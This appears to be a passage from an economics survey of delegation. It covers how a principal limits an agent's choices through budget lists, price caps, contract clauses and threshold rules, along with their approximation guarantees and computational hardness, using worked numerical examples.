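These costs came from tasks with meaningless letters and differed widely between people. After allowing for each subject's average, the number of modes accounted for only about a quarter of the remaining variation. The experiment is better evidence of which features make a rule harder to follow than of how much a real rulebook costs.

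### Finding the best restriction

A restriction can be easy to write and follow but hard to find. In *Simple Delegated Choice*, Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) consider a firm that lets a specialist choose a piece of equipment. The firm knows the prices, while the specialist knows the quality of each machine and does not care about the price. The firm decides which machines the specialist may choose.

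With 30 machines there are more than a billion possible lists. Each is easy to write, since it takes one yes or no per machine. But Khodabakhsh and his colleagues proved that finding the best list is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of machines unless P equals NP, which is an open question. A price cap is much easier to choose, because the firm has to compare at most 30 of them.

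The same difficulty can arise when the principal designs the agent's rule. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) studies how to build a machine that a person can hand some decisions to. Finding the best machine is NP-hard even if the person and the machine share no inputs. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a principal with a short list or a convenient problem may still find the best answer.

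### Seeing a rule and taking it in

Transparency is how much of the agent's function the principal can observe and understand. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, define it in a way that covers both observing and understanding. The agent chooses a function f, and the principal sees only a description of it, Ef. If two functions have the same description, the principal has to permit both or forbid both. Transparency is complete when no two functions share a description, and absent when all functions have the same one.

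The description may leave things out because the function has too many parameters to communicate, or because its owner wants to keep it secret. Disclosure solves only the second problem, since a large function is still hard to understand once it is disclosed.

Suppose a bank's rule for granting loans depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, and the bank publishes it as a table with one row for each combination. A regulator can look up any of the table's 1,048,576 rows but cannot read them all. If 100 rows are objectionable, a random check of 1,000 rows has a 9% chance of finding at least one. The same table might have a short description, such as "lend if at least 12 answers are yes". Publishing that sentence would make the rule transparent without changing any decisions.

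A short formula can also be secret. Suppose the bank lends to everyone whose credit score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above a secret cutoff. If a regulator knows the form of the rule and can submit test applications, each one can halve the range of possible cutoffs. Ten applications narrow the range to less than 0.001. Secrecy therefore protects a rule much less when the rule comes from a small class and outsiders can test it.

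A function can also be easier to describe than its number of parameters suggests. A neural network, a function built from layers of simple units with adjustable weights, may have millions of parameters and still give almost the same output as a weighted sum of its inputs. A regulator could then learn most of what the network does from a few numbers. But if the network's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the weighted sum accounts for 99% of their variance, the remaining 1% could mean that every score is off by one point, or that one applicant in a hundred is off by 10 points and the rest are exact. In the second case, the simple description is of little use to a regulator who cares mainly about the applicants with the large errors.

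### Limits on the principal and limits on the agent

The length of a restriction does not determine how much it limits the complexity of the agent's rule. "Use at most three facts about the applicant" may force a loan officer to ignore most of what they know. "Lend no more than 50,000 euros" is about as short, but it leaves the officer free to use any method, however elaborate, for loans up to that amount.

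The effects of complexity can also depend on who bears the burden. In the pricing model of Lahr and his colleagues, the best menu grows steadily as it becomes cheaper for the seller to add varieties. As the menu becomes easier for buyers to examine, the best menu may shrink at times before eventually becoming large.

| Measure | Whom it limits | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of permitted actions | The principal's restriction | The agent has to settle for the nearest permitted action |
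| Parameters describing the permitted set | The principal's restriction | The set has the wrong shape, for example no gap where one would help |
| Contingencies in a contract | The principal's restriction | Rigidity or too much discretion |
| Size of the function: inputs, tree depth, description length, VC dimension | The agent's rule | The decision ignores useful information or responds to it too crudely |
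| Effort of following a rule or choosing from a set | The agent's rule | The agent demands compensation, avoids the rule or makes a worse choice |
| Difficulty of computing the best restriction | The principal's restriction | The principal settles for a worse restriction than she could have written |
| Limited transparency | The principal's restriction | The agent follows their own preferences in the part the principal cannot see |

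## Limiting the number of permitted actions or contract clauses

Some organizations cannot let an agent choose any amount up to a cap, because somebody has to set up each option in advance. Kolotilin and colleagues mention companies that configure their management software to make certain decisions unavailable. Suppose head office chooses which n amounts its budgeting software lists for the manager.

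### The best list of n budgets

A list is an interval with n − 1 gaps, so most of the work is already done. Let y₁ be the lowest budget on the list and yₙ the highest. If the manager could choose anything between them, head office's expected loss in the uniform example would be

[y₁³ + (1 − yₙ)³]/3 + b²(yₙ − y₁),

which comes from integrating the squared error over all states, as for the cap. Each gap of width w then adds w³/12. For given values of y₁ and yₙ, the gaps cost least when they all have the same width d, because a gap's cost rises faster and faster as it widens. With equal spacing, the gaps add (n − 1)d³/12 in total.

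It remains to place the two ends. Raising y₁ slightly increases the loss in the weakest markets at a rate of y₁². It also shortens the range over which the manager overspends by b on average, which saves b², and it narrows the gaps, which saves d²/4. At the best list these effects cancel out, so

y₁ = √(b² + d²/4).

The same argument at the top puts yₙ equally far below 1. Since the n − 1 gaps have to fill the space between the two ends,

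(n − 1)d = 1 − 2√(b² + d²/4).

For n = 2 the solution is d = 1/2 − 2b². For longer lists it is

d = [n − 1 − √(1 + 4b²n(n − 2))] / [n(n − 2)].

Kolotilin and colleagues derive the same list as a step in their own analysis, and extend it to other symmetric convex losses.

With a bias of 100,000 euros and room for two budgets, head office should offer 260,000 and 740,000. The manager takes the higher one whenever the useful amount is above 400,000, although head office would prefer the manager to wait until it reaches 500,000. Both budgets are higher than head office would choose for the years in which the manager takes them, when the useful amount averages 200,000 and 700,000 respectively. Head office sets them higher because raising both budgets together makes the manager wait for stronger demand before taking the higher one.

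| Budgets on the list (b = 0.1) | Lowest and highest | Spacing | Loss | Share of the best interval's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | – | 0.0833 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.260 and 0.740 | 0.480 | 0.0257 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.186 and 0.814 | 0.314 | 0.0157 | 91% |
| 6 | 0.125 and 0.875 | 0.150 | 0.0102 | 98% |
| 7 | 0.119 and 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.0098 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.109 and 0.891 | 0.087 | 0.0092 | 99% |
| Best interval | 0.100 and 0.900 | 0 | 0.0087 | 100% |

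Most of the improvement over head office deciding alone, shown in the last column, comes from the second budget. A second option can also help beyond the uniform example. Kolotilin and colleagues use a result of Alonso and Matouschek's to show that, when the principal has squared losses and the agent's losses are symmetric, some list of two actions beats deciding alone whenever any permitted set does.

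Full discretion gives a loss of 0.0100, so seven well-chosen budgets are better than letting the manager spend anything, and six are slightly worse.

### How fast the loss shrinks

Head office does not need the exact solution to do well. If it simply spaces n budgets evenly from b to 1 − b, its loss exceeds that of the best interval by

(1 − 2b)³ / [12(n − 1)²].

The best list does at least as well as an evenly spaced one, and the difference disappears for long lists. Doubling the length of a long list cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. With a bias of 100,000, the rule "any multiple of 100,000 from 100,000 to 900,000" gives a loss of 0.0093, which is 0.3% more than the loss from the best list of nine.

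The shortfall also depends on the bias. With an unbiased manager, a list of n budgets causes a loss of 1/(12n²), all of it due to the limit on the number of budgets. A biased manager gets a narrower range, so the same number of budgets covers it more finely. A list needs at least two budgets to beat full discretion when the bias is 200,000 euros, seven when it is 100,000, and 20 when it is 50,000. If head office can only manage a short list, it should use one for managers it disagrees with and give full discretion to those whose preferences are closest to its own.

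A list that covers several decisions at once needs many more entries. For example, offering seven budgets for each of two branches takes 49 pairs. With k decisions and n entries, the shortfall falls only in proportion to n^(−2/k), so halving the spacing in both of two decisions requires a list four times as long.

Head office may also choose how many budgets to list. If each entry adds 0.001 to its loss, the best list has five budgets. If each adds 0.0001, it has ten. *Optimally Coarse Contracts* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2023) reaches a more general conclusion in a model with payments, where the principal bears a cost for making the contract more precise. If that cost comes from having to distinguish actions when writing the contract, the best contract specifies finitely many actions, however small the cost, so the continuous range below a cap is optimal only if there is no cost of precision.

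### Lists for a few possible states

In the branch with five equally likely levels of demand, a list of five budgets gave head office its first-best outcome for any bias up to 125,000 euros. Anesi and Seidmann also solve the problem for larger biases.

At a bias of 200,000 euros, their formula gives budgets of 60,000, 340,000, 560,000, 840,000 and 1.06 million euros. In each of the four weaker markets, the manager is indifferent between the budget intended for that market and the next one up, and takes the lower one. The manager overspends by 60,000 or 90,000 euros, compared with 200,000 under full discretion, and the loss falls from 0.0400 to 0.0054.

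The highest budget on this list is more than head office would want to spend in any market, but lowering it would tempt the manager to choose it in the second-strongest market too. Anesi and Seidmann suggest that academic tenure may work similarly, with a university offering good candidates overly generous terms so that its dean is willing to dismiss the weak ones.

The best list gets shorter in steps as the bias grows. It has five budgets up to a bias of 250,000, four up to 375,000, three up to 500,000 and two up to 625,000. Above that, head office decides alone. Between these steps, every budget on the list rises with the bias. A limit of three entries therefore has no effect once the bias exceeds 375,000.

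Below that point, the limit increases head office's loss, and deleting entries from the longer list may not produce the best shorter one. For example, a branch might have four equally likely levels of demand, from zero to 1 million euros, and a bias of 200,000. The best list contains budgets of about 33,000, 367,000, 700,000 and 1.033 million, with a loss of 0.0011. The best list of two contains 200,000 and 867,000, with a loss of 0.0289. Neither budget is on the longer list. The two-budget list still achieves about 80% of the gain from delegating, similar to the pair of budgets in the uniform example.

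### When head office may overrule the manager

These results assume that head office accepts whatever budget the manager picks. In Kolotilin and colleagues' model of limited commitment, head office may instead switch to another budget on the list after hearing the manager's recommendation.

Suppose the budgets are a distance d apart. A manager who recommends a budget y from the middle of the list reveals that the useful amount averages y − b. Head office would rather switch to the next budget down, y − d, if that is closer to y − b than y is, so it will accept the recommendation only if d is at least 2b. Head office can therefore credibly keep fewer than 1/(2b) + 1 budgets.

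At a bias of 100,000 euros, that means at most five budgets, 200,000 apart: 100,000, 300,000, 500,000, 700,000 and 900,000. The loss is 0.0113. With full commitment, the best list of five would give a loss of 0.0110, so here the weaker commitment adds little to the loss beyond the effect of limiting the list's length. Non-binding advice would give a loss of at least 0.0300.

At a bias of 200,000, head office could credibly keep three budgets only if they were 100,000, 500,000 and 900,000. The manager would recommend 900,000 in half of all years, including many in which the branch can use little more than 500,000, and the loss would be 0.0433. With two budgets, 290,000 and 710,000, the loss falls to 0.0392. This is also slightly better than full discretion, even though head office has promised less. Kolotilin and colleagues find that two is the best number for large biases, and they use this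 to explain why the tenure system offers a choice between promotion and dismissal.

A short list may not survive if the two sides can renegotiate, because after the recommendation both might prefer an amount that is not on it. Kolotilin and colleagues show that in the uniform example with squared losses, there is a list that withstands renegotiation, and it has as many entries as the principal can credibly keep. Renegotiation can therefore prevent the principal from benefiting from a shorter list.

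For very small biases, the principal's loss under this weaker commitment approaches 4b²/3. The principal loses about b² with the best permitted set under full commitment, and about b/3, a far larger amount, with non-binding advice. Being able to rule actions out in advance thus gives the principal most of the benefit of commitment when the agent is only slightly biased.

### An agent who knows less

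A short list of permitted actions or contract clauses prevents the agent from using some of what it knows. Such a list can work better when the agent knows less, because the agent then has fewer opportunities to exploit gaps in the list.

Suppose the manager again chooses from the five budgets from 100,000 to 900,000, with a bias of 100,000, and head office promises to accept the choice. Suppose also that the manager learns only which fifth of the range contains the useful amount. A manager who learns that it lies between 200,000 and 400,000 expects it to be 300,000 on average and would like to spend 400,000. That is halfway between the permitted budgets of 300,000 and 500,000, so the manager is just willing to take 300,000, which head office would also choose with the same information. The loss is 0.0033. With a fully informed manager, the loss from the same list would be more than three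 times as large, and the loss from the best permitted set of any length would be more than twice as large.

*Optimal Delegation with Information Manipulation* (Lou 2021) considers a principal who cannot process the information herself but controls both the permitted actions and what the agent learns. Under certain conditions, her best policy permits a finite list of actions and divides the states into intervals. Within those limits, the agent does exactly what she would want. A limit on the number of permitted actions therefore does not make her worse off, provided it allows at least as many actions as this list contains.

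Anesi and Seidmann find something similar when the principal cannot control information but can choose whom to appoint. In the branch with four levels of demand, suppose the bias is 400,000 euros. A fully informed manager gets a list of three budgets, for a loss of 0.0422. A manager who can only tell the two weaker markets from the two stronger ones gets a list of two budgets, 233,000 and 900,000 euros, for a loss of 0.0322. Anesi and Seidmann prove that, with at least four states, the principal prefers some less informed agent at every intermediate bias. At small biases the principal does better with the fully informed agent, whose decisions are nearly first best.

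### Short menus in markets

The shortfall also shrinks with 1/n² when people pay for what they choose. Wilson (1989), in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing*, studied how to ration electricity and other goods that suppliers cannot store. A spot market can direct scarce power to the customers who value it most, but it is expensive to organize. Under priority service, customers instead sign contracts that fix their place in the queue. Wilson concludes that priority service can achieve most of the efficiency gains of a spot market if customers' preferences are stable.

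A few priority classes can achieve most of the gain from serving customers in exact order of value rather than using random blackouts. If customers' values and the share of demand that the supplier can meet are both uniformly distributed, n classes of equal size achieve 1 − 1/n² of that gain. Two classes achieve 75% and five achieve 96%.

Bergemann, Shen and colleagues, in *Mechanism Design with Limited Information*, prove the same rate for a seller who offers buyers n combinations of quality and price. They treat the menu as a quantization problem, after the engineering technique of rounding a continuous signal to a few levels. *Coarse Information Design* (2023) describes the seller's best finite menu, which divides buyers into adjacent groups and gives each group one option, much as the list of budgets divides the states.

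More options also help a seller who knows less about demand. In *Mean-Variance Finite-Menu Pricing* (2026), the seller knows only the mean and variance of buyers' values and would ideally randomize over a continuum of prices. With only N prices, expected revenue never falls as N grows, and it converges to the unrestricted optimum.

Short menus can do much worse when the seller has several goods. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Nisan (2016), in *The Menu-Size Complexity of Revenue Approximation*, consider a buyer whose values for the goods are independent and add up. The best menu may have infinitely many entries, but a finite size that depends only on the number of goods and ε is enough to earn a share 1 − ε of the best revenue, for any ε > 0. Hart and Nisan proved in *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods* that when the values are correlated, no fixed menu size guarantees any positive fraction of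 the best revenue.

*Agent-Designed Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) gives a guarantee that grows much more slowly than in the uniform example. In its model, a service provider offers customers a menu of payment schemes, and customers cannot observe what the provider then does. A menu of k schemes secures at least k/m of the best payoff, where m is the smaller of the number of customer types and the number of possible actions. With 20 customer types and 20 possible actions, five schemes secure at least a quarter of the best payoff, and exactly a quarter in the worst case.

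The difference lies in what happens to somebody whose preferred option is missing. The branch manager takes a neighbouring budget, and a small error costs little when losses are squared. In the worst cases for a service provider, the other options may be useless to the customer, so each missing one forfeits its whole value. A principal who has to shorten a list should therefore ask how close the remaining actions are as substitutes. (A comparable question arises when the agent picks from a list of concrete proposals, where approximation guarantees take the place of exact losses.)

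Limiting menu size can also make the problem tractable. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can come within any constant factor of the provider's best unrestricted menu. But if the menu is limited to a fixed number of schemes, an algorithm can find the best such menu in polynomial time.

### Limiting the clauses in a contract

When the principal has several agents instead of one, limiting the length of contracts can also affect who should make the decisions. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1997), in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, study a principal with two agents, each of whom privately knows their own production cost. Unlike Holmström's model, theirs includes payments, and delegation means that one agent, the manager, has authority to hire and pay the other.

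If contracts can be as long as the principal likes, she has no reason to delegate, because central contracting does at least as well. Under the revelation principle, she can ask both agents for everything they know and then order whatever would have happened under delegation.

This argument requires a contract that specifies production and payment for every possible combination of costs. Melumad and colleagues instead allow only a finite number of contingencies. Under central contracting, each agent can then send only one of a few reports, such as "high cost" or "low cost", so the principal never learns the exact costs. A manager who makes the production decisions can use their own exact cost. Melumad and colleagues call this the flexibility gain from delegation. Delegation also causes a control loss, because the manager profits by offering the other agent too little.

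They illustrate this with a buyer who needs one unit from either of two suppliers. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 1 million euros. With an unlimited contract, the buyer buys from the cheaper supplier and pays 666,667 euros on average.

With four contingencies allowed, the best central contract of this type has supplier 1 report whether its cost is below or above 500,000. The buyer then offers supplier 2 the order at 250,000 after a low report or 750,000 after a high one, and supplier 1 produces if supplier 2 declines. The average payment rises to 687,500 because the order sometimes goes to the more expensive supplier.

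Under delegation, the buyer contracts only with supplier 1, who can subcontract to supplier 2. Without a correction, supplier 1 would offer supplier 2 half its own cost, since a low offer is profitable if accepted. The buyer therefore charges supplier 1 a fee for producing the unit itself, 250,000 after a low report and 750,000 after a high one, and offsets the fee with a fixed payment. If supplier 1's cost is 450,000, it then offers 350,000, compared with an ideal offer of 450,000 and an offer of 250,000 under the central contract. Delegation halves the error in every case and lowers the average payment to 671,875.

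| How the buyer places the order | Average payment (euros) |
|---|---|
| Unlimited central contract | 666,667 |
| Delegation with four contingencies | 671,875 |
| Central contract with four contingencies | 687,500 |
| Delegation, if the buyer cannot see who produces | 750,000 |

If supplier 1 can choose among k reports instead of two, the average payment exceeds the ideal by 1/(12k²) million euros under central contracting and 1/(48k²) million under delegation. In this example, delegating therefore reduces the excess payment by as much as doubling the number of reports in the central contract would.

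Melumad and colleagues prove that delegation is never worse for any number of contingencies, even though the subcontract needs fewer contingencies than the second agent's contract with the principal would. Delegation is strictly better if the second agent's reports are useful and a change in one agent's production always requires a change in the other's. If the two agents' tasks are unrelated, the manager's information about their own cost does not help decide what the other agent should do.

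The proof also assumes that the principal can observe how much the manager produces. In the last row of the table, the buyer cannot observe this, so it cannot charge supplier 1 for keeping the order. It pays a flat 750,000, and supplier 1 keeps the benefit of its better information. Delegation is then worse than the central contract with four contingencies.

The agents must also be risk-neutral and unable to collude, and the manager must accept the main contract before negotiating with the other agent. If one of these conditions fails in a way that would make delegation worse with unlimited contracts, central contracting is better once the contract can be long enough. Suppose collusion would cost the buyer 10,000 euros per order under delegation. Delegation would still be cheaper with two possible reports but not with three, because its advantage shrinks with the square of the number of reports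 while the cost of collusion does not shrink.

With only one agent, delegation loses its flexibility gain, because a limit on contingencies restricts a list of permitted outputs just as much as a list of reports. Central and delegated contracts then do equally well. This is the equivalence between formulas and permitted sets from Holmström's model, with a limit added to both. If the limit applies only to what the agent can report, delegation is generally better again, because the agent can choose among infinitely many outputs without describing the state.

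According to Melumad and colleagues, Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström objected to counting contingencies because a contract that ties a price to inflation covers infinitely many cases in one line. Melumad and colleagues reply that many contracts depend on a mixture of quality, cost and technology that no short formula can express, so the parties have to list the cases. The paper's result therefore matters most for such contracts.

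### When every sentence costs money

Battigalli and Maggi assume that the principal pays for the detail she writes into a contract. They show that the best contract can then be too rigid in some places and leave too much discretion in others. A fixed limit on length, by contrast, does not explain which parts she should leave out.

In their airport example, the agent should search only red bags. Suppose 90% of bags are red, each sentence costs c euros, and doing the task correctly throughout the contract is worth 1,000 euros. The contingent clause takes two sentences and yields 1,000 − 2c. The rigid clause, "search the bag", is right 90% of the time and yields 900 − c. Writing nothing yields zero, because this agent would always do the opposite of what the principal wants. The contingent clause is best if a sentence costs less than 100 euros, the rigid clause if it costs between 100 and 900,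 and writing nothing if it costs more.

If only 60% of bags are red, the rigid clause is best only when a sentence costs between 400 and 600 euros. Greater uncertainty replaces some rigid clauses with contingent ones and removes others. If a sentence costs 150 euros, the principal should write the rigid clause when 90% of bags are red and the contingent one when 60% are. She should leave out a task worth only 100 euros, because even one sentence would cost more than that. The cost of writing can therefore lead her to use contingent clauses for some tasks, rigid clauses for others, and none for the rest.

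In a long relationship, the parties can also spread the cost of writing clauses over time. In their model of repeated contracting, Battigalli and Maggi find that the best plan is sometimes a default rule that ignores events, with exceptions that the parties add and pay for only when they need them. The parties can also rely on informal agreements, which hold because both want the relationship to continue.

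The airport agent is an extreme case. Suppose instead that the agent would make the right decision 95% of the time without any instruction. Giving no instruction is then worth 950 euros, so the rigid clause, which leads to the right decision only 90% of the time, would be harmful even if it cost nothing to write. The contingent clause would be worth writing only if each sentence cost less than 25 euros. When the agent's own choices are this close to what the principal wants, a high cost of writing does little harm, because the best contract would be nearly empty anyway.

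## Simple rules for choosing among listed options

Many decisions, unlike setting a budget, involve options that are not close substitutes. When a branch manager chooses a project or a supplier, for example, two options with similar descriptions can differ greatly in value, and the options may have no natural order in which to set a cap. The best permitted set can then be irregular and impossible to describe briefly. Much of the research on such choices therefore studies how much value a simple rule guarantees the principal.

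Papers usually measure a simple rule by its approximation ratio, which is the worst-case value of the principal's expected payoff under the rule divided by a benchmark payoff. A ratio of one half means that the principal's expected payoff is always at least half the benchmark. The benchmark can be the first best or the payoff from the best permitted set, and the two can differ greatly. Payoffs here are amounts the principal wants to maximize, such as profits, rather than squared losses.

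### When the principal can check the proposal

*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies a principal who can verify the characteristics of the project the agent proposes but does not know which other projects were available. In Holmström's model, by contrast, every action is always available, but the principal does not know what each one is worth.

Their 2008 working version uses merger control to illustrate the problem. Suppose a firm could merge with either company A, which would raise profits by 10 million euros and cost consumers 4 million, or company B, which would raise profits by 6 million and benefit consumers by 5 million. If the regulator permits every merger with a positive total gain, the firm proposes A, for a total gain of 6 million. If the regulator permits only mergers that do not harm consumers, the firm proposes B, for a total gain of 11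 million. A regulator who cares about the total gain can therefore do better by considering only the effect on consumers. However, the stricter rule forgoes a gain of 6 million if A is the only possible partner.

Armstrong and Vickers show that the best rule permits a project only if it gives the principal a minimum benefit, and that this minimum is higher for projects the agent likes more. For a project exactly at the minimum, the principal is indifferent between accepting it and getting the agent's next-best permitted project. She therefore refuses some projects that would benefit her.

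For example, suppose the number of projects follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of four. Each project gives the manager a benefit u between 0 and 1 and head office a benefit v between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely and independent. If head office cares only about v, the condition in the paper gives the rule "accept if v is at least u/(1 + u)". The minimum v is close to 0 for a project that barely benefits the manager and rises to 0.5 for a project with the highest possible u. With twelve projects on average, the minimum at the highest u is 0.75, because the manager is more likely to have a good alternative.

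To apply this rule, head office must observe the manager's benefit from the proposal and know how such benefits are distributed. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, asked how well the principal can do with a single number instead. In their model, the agent has n independent projects and proposes one. The principal checks only the project's value to her and accepts it if that value reaches a fixed threshold. They proved that some threshold always secures at least half the first best, however the agent ranks the projects.

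### Why one threshold secures half

The result follows from a theorem about gambling called the prophet inequality. A gambler sees independent random prizes one at a time and must either take the current prize and stop or give it up for good. A "prophet" knows all the prizes in advance and takes the largest. A gambler who knows the distribution of each prize can earn at least half as much as the prophet on average. *Matroid Prophet Inequalities* (Kleinberg and Weinberg, 2012) attributes the theorem to Krengel, Sucheston and Garling.

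The manager proposes their favorite project among those that pass head office's test. A gambler who went through the projects from the manager's favorite to their least favorite and took the first prize above the threshold would end up with the same one. The manager's order of preference may depend on what the projects are worth to head office, so the proof has to work for every order.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg set the threshold at the median value of the best project. A different threshold, from *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026), allows a shorter proof. It is the number t that equals the sum of all projects' expected excesses, where a project's expected excess is the average of max(x − t, 0) and x is its value to head office. That sum falls as t rises, so there is only one such t.

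The best project is never worth more than t plus the sum of all the excesses. The first best is therefore at most t + t = 2t.

Let p be the probability that at least one project passes the test. Whenever one does, the manager proposes a project worth at least t, as long as they gain something from every project, which contributes at least pt to head office's payoff. If only one project passes, the manager has to propose it, and head office also gets its excess over t. For any given project, the probability that no other project passes is at least 1 − p, and it does not depend on that project's value because the values are independent. The excesses therefore contribute at least (1 − p)t. The two contributions total at least t, which is half of 2t.

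No rule that simply accepts or rejects proposals can guarantee more. Suppose one project is always worth 1, another is worth 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, and the manager always prefers the safe one. The first best, which is to choose the more valuable project every time, is worth 1.99 on average. If head office accepts the safe project, the manager always proposes it, and head office earns 1. If head office refuses the safe project, it can get only the risky one, which is also worth 1 on average.

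Kleinberg and Kleinberg built a similar case in which all projects have the same distribution, so identical distributions alone do not improve the guarantee. The guaranteed share rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the manager's benefit from a project is also independent of its value to head office and both have continuous distributions. If head office can also observe the manager's benefit and demands more from projects the manager likes, the share approaches 74.5% as the number of projects grows.

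A similar rule works when the agent has to bear a cost to find out whether each option is feasible. The principal divides that cost by the probability that the option is feasible, subtracts the result from the option's value, and applies the threshold to what remains. Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved that this also earns her at least half of what she could earn by searching herself, after costs. If the agent can investigate only a limited number of options, the guarantee falls to about 32%.

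### What a worst-case guarantee tells the principal

The guarantee of one half is a minimum across all distributions and preferences, and the payoff in a particular case may be much higher. Suppose the manager has five projects, each equally likely to be worth anything between zero and 1 million euros to head office. The first best is 833,000 euros, and the threshold from the proof is 537,000 euros.

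| Manager's preferences | Manager may propose anything | Threshold of 537,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to head office's | 500,000 (60% of first best) | 734,000 (88%) |
| Exactly opposed to head office's | 167,000 (20%) | 655,000 (79%) |

Head office still gets 79% of the first best if the manager always proposes the worst acceptable project. The threshold also costs little when the manager is less hostile. If head office knew that the manager's preferences were unrelated to its own, the best single threshold would be about 585,000 euros, and head office would earn only 4,000 euros more by using it.

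In other cases the guarantee is almost uninformative. If every project is worth between 900,000 and 1.1 million euros, half the first best is roughly 500,000, but head office would earn at least 900,000 by picking a project at random. A principal therefore cannot use an approximation ratio alone to decide whether to delegate, or which of two rules would suit her better.

The principal can set the threshold without knowing what the agent wants, which is often the hardest thing to find out. She does need to know how many projects the agent has and how their values are distributed. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that with a single agent, no rule that ignores these distributions can guarantee any fixed share of the first best.

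### When the principal cannot check values

The principal often cannot verify what a proposal is worth, even after the agent has made it. Khodabakhsh and colleagues assume that she can only rule each option in or out in advance, as when a firm decides which machines a specialist may buy. The agent's payoff from an option is its value to the principal plus a fixed bias that both know.

Suppose option 1 is worth 1 to both parties. Option 2 is worth 0 or 1.5 to the principal with equal probability, and the agent gets an extra 0.6 from it. If the principal permits both, the agent compares 1 with either 0.6 or 2.1 and chooses option 2 only when it is worth 1.5 to the principal. She earns 1.25 on average, which is the first best. If the agent's extra benefit is 1.2 instead, he compares 1 with either 1.2 or 2.7 and always chooses option 2, so the principal earns only 0.75 on average. She should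 then forbid option 2 and earn 1.

As with budgets, the agent gets more freedom when the bias is small. But here the bias does not reduce the principal's payoff until it reaches 1, when the payoff from permitting both options drops by 0.5. A principal who could check the value would avoid this drop by accepting option 2 only when it is worth 1.5.

With more options, the inability to check can lose her nearly all of the first best. Suppose 20 suppliers are each worth almost 1 million euros with a probability of 5% and otherwise nothing. The manager's private benefit is 1 million from the first supplier, 2 million from the second, and so on. At least one supplier is valuable with a probability of 64%, so the first best is about 640,000 euros. But the manager always picks the last permitted supplier on the list, so every permitted set earns less than 50,000. As the number of suppliers grows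 and each one's chance of being valuable shrinks in proportion, the ratio of the first best to what she earns grows without limit. No rule of this kind, however complex, can therefore guarantee a fixed share of the first best.

Khodabakhsh and colleagues therefore use the best permitted set as the benchmark. They prove that if the values are independent and never negative, the principal can get at least a third of this benchmark by permitting all options whose bias is below a suitable threshold. For the firm buying a machine, the threshold is a price cap.

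Let B be the largest bias in the best permitted set. The agent can always choose the option with that bias, so their choice gives them at least B. A choice with bias b is therefore worth at least B − b to the principal. Let D be the average of this minimum over the agent's choices, and let S be the average amount the principal earns above it. The principal therefore earns S + D on average from the best set.

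If the principal permits every option with a bias of up to B, the agent is at least as well off as under the best set. Since the bias accounts for at most B of the agent's payoff, the principal earns at least S.

A lower threshold of B − D/2 gives the principal at least D/2. It excludes only choices that guarantee the principal less than D/2 each, so the remaining choices still provide at least half of D. However, the threshold may also admit options that the best set leaves out. Because values are independent, one can fix the values of these extra options at their worst combination for the principal without affecting the other options. If the agent's favourite among the extra options gives the agent less than B, it never displaces a choice from the best set. If it gives the agent B or more, the agent always gets at least B from an option with a bias of at most B − D/2, so the principal gets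 at least D/2.

The best set's payoff is therefore at most the payoff from the higher threshold plus twice the payoff from the lower one, so the better of the two thresholds earns at least a third of the best set's payoff.

In some cases, no threshold does better than this. In one, the best set contains three options and yields about 0.030. Two of them are each worth 1 with a probability of 1%, and the third is always worth 0.01. Two other options have biases between those of the useful ones and are just attractive enough that the agent chooses them instead. A threshold high enough to include all three useful options also admits these two, and every threshold yields only about 0.010.

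The loss from using a simple rule can be much smaller in less contrived cases. Khodabakhsh, Liu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Delegation*, give an example with three machines that cost 1, 3 and 4. The best rule forbids the middle one and earns the firm 4, while the best price cap earns 3.33, or 83% as much. A gap in the price range helps the firm because the specialist would otherwise choose the middle machine too often when the cheapest one is the better purchase.

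### Finding the best list

The best threshold is easy to find, but finding the best permitted set is NP-hard, even with independent values. Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove this by starting from the known hard problem of deciding whether some of a collection of whole numbers add up to exactly half the total. They turn each number into an option with a rare good outcome and a rare bad one. As the principal permits more of these options, the harm from the bad outcomes grows in proportion to the sum of their numbers, while the benefit from the good outcomes grows more and more slowly. Her payoff is highest when the numbers of the permitted options add up to exactly half the total. A fast method for always finding the best permitted set would therefore also solve the number problem quickly.

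This hardness applies only to finding the exact optimum. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (Bowers, Garbea and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that comes as close to the best permitted set as the principal likes. For any fixed accuracy, its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, but it rises exponentially with the accuracy she demands. The algorithm can ignore most near-ties between options, which are hard to track, because they occur mainly when the agent's best option is poor by the agent's standards, and the principal earns little in those cases. Under the best set, the tenth of cases that are worst for the agent provide at most a fifth of her payoff.

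With enough computing time, then, a principal can get much more than a third of the optimum. She may still prefer a price cap because it is easier to write, explain and enforce than an irregular list of machines, but computational difficulty is a weaker reason to choose a cap than the NP-hardness result suggests.

### Where the threshold guarantee fails

Sometimes the agent has an outside option that the principal cannot forbid. A shop, for example, can decide which products to stock but cannot stop customers from buying elsewhere. A threshold still secures a third of the optimum if the outside option has a fixed value, but Khodabakhsh and colleagues show that this guarantee disappears if the value is random.

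The proof above relies on the agent choosing one of the permitted options. A decoy did limited harm because the agent took either the decoy or something they liked even more, and both were worth at least D/2 to the principal. With a random outside option, the agent may take that instead. The agent still prefers the decoy to options that are better for the principal, but now takes it only when the outside option happens to be poor.

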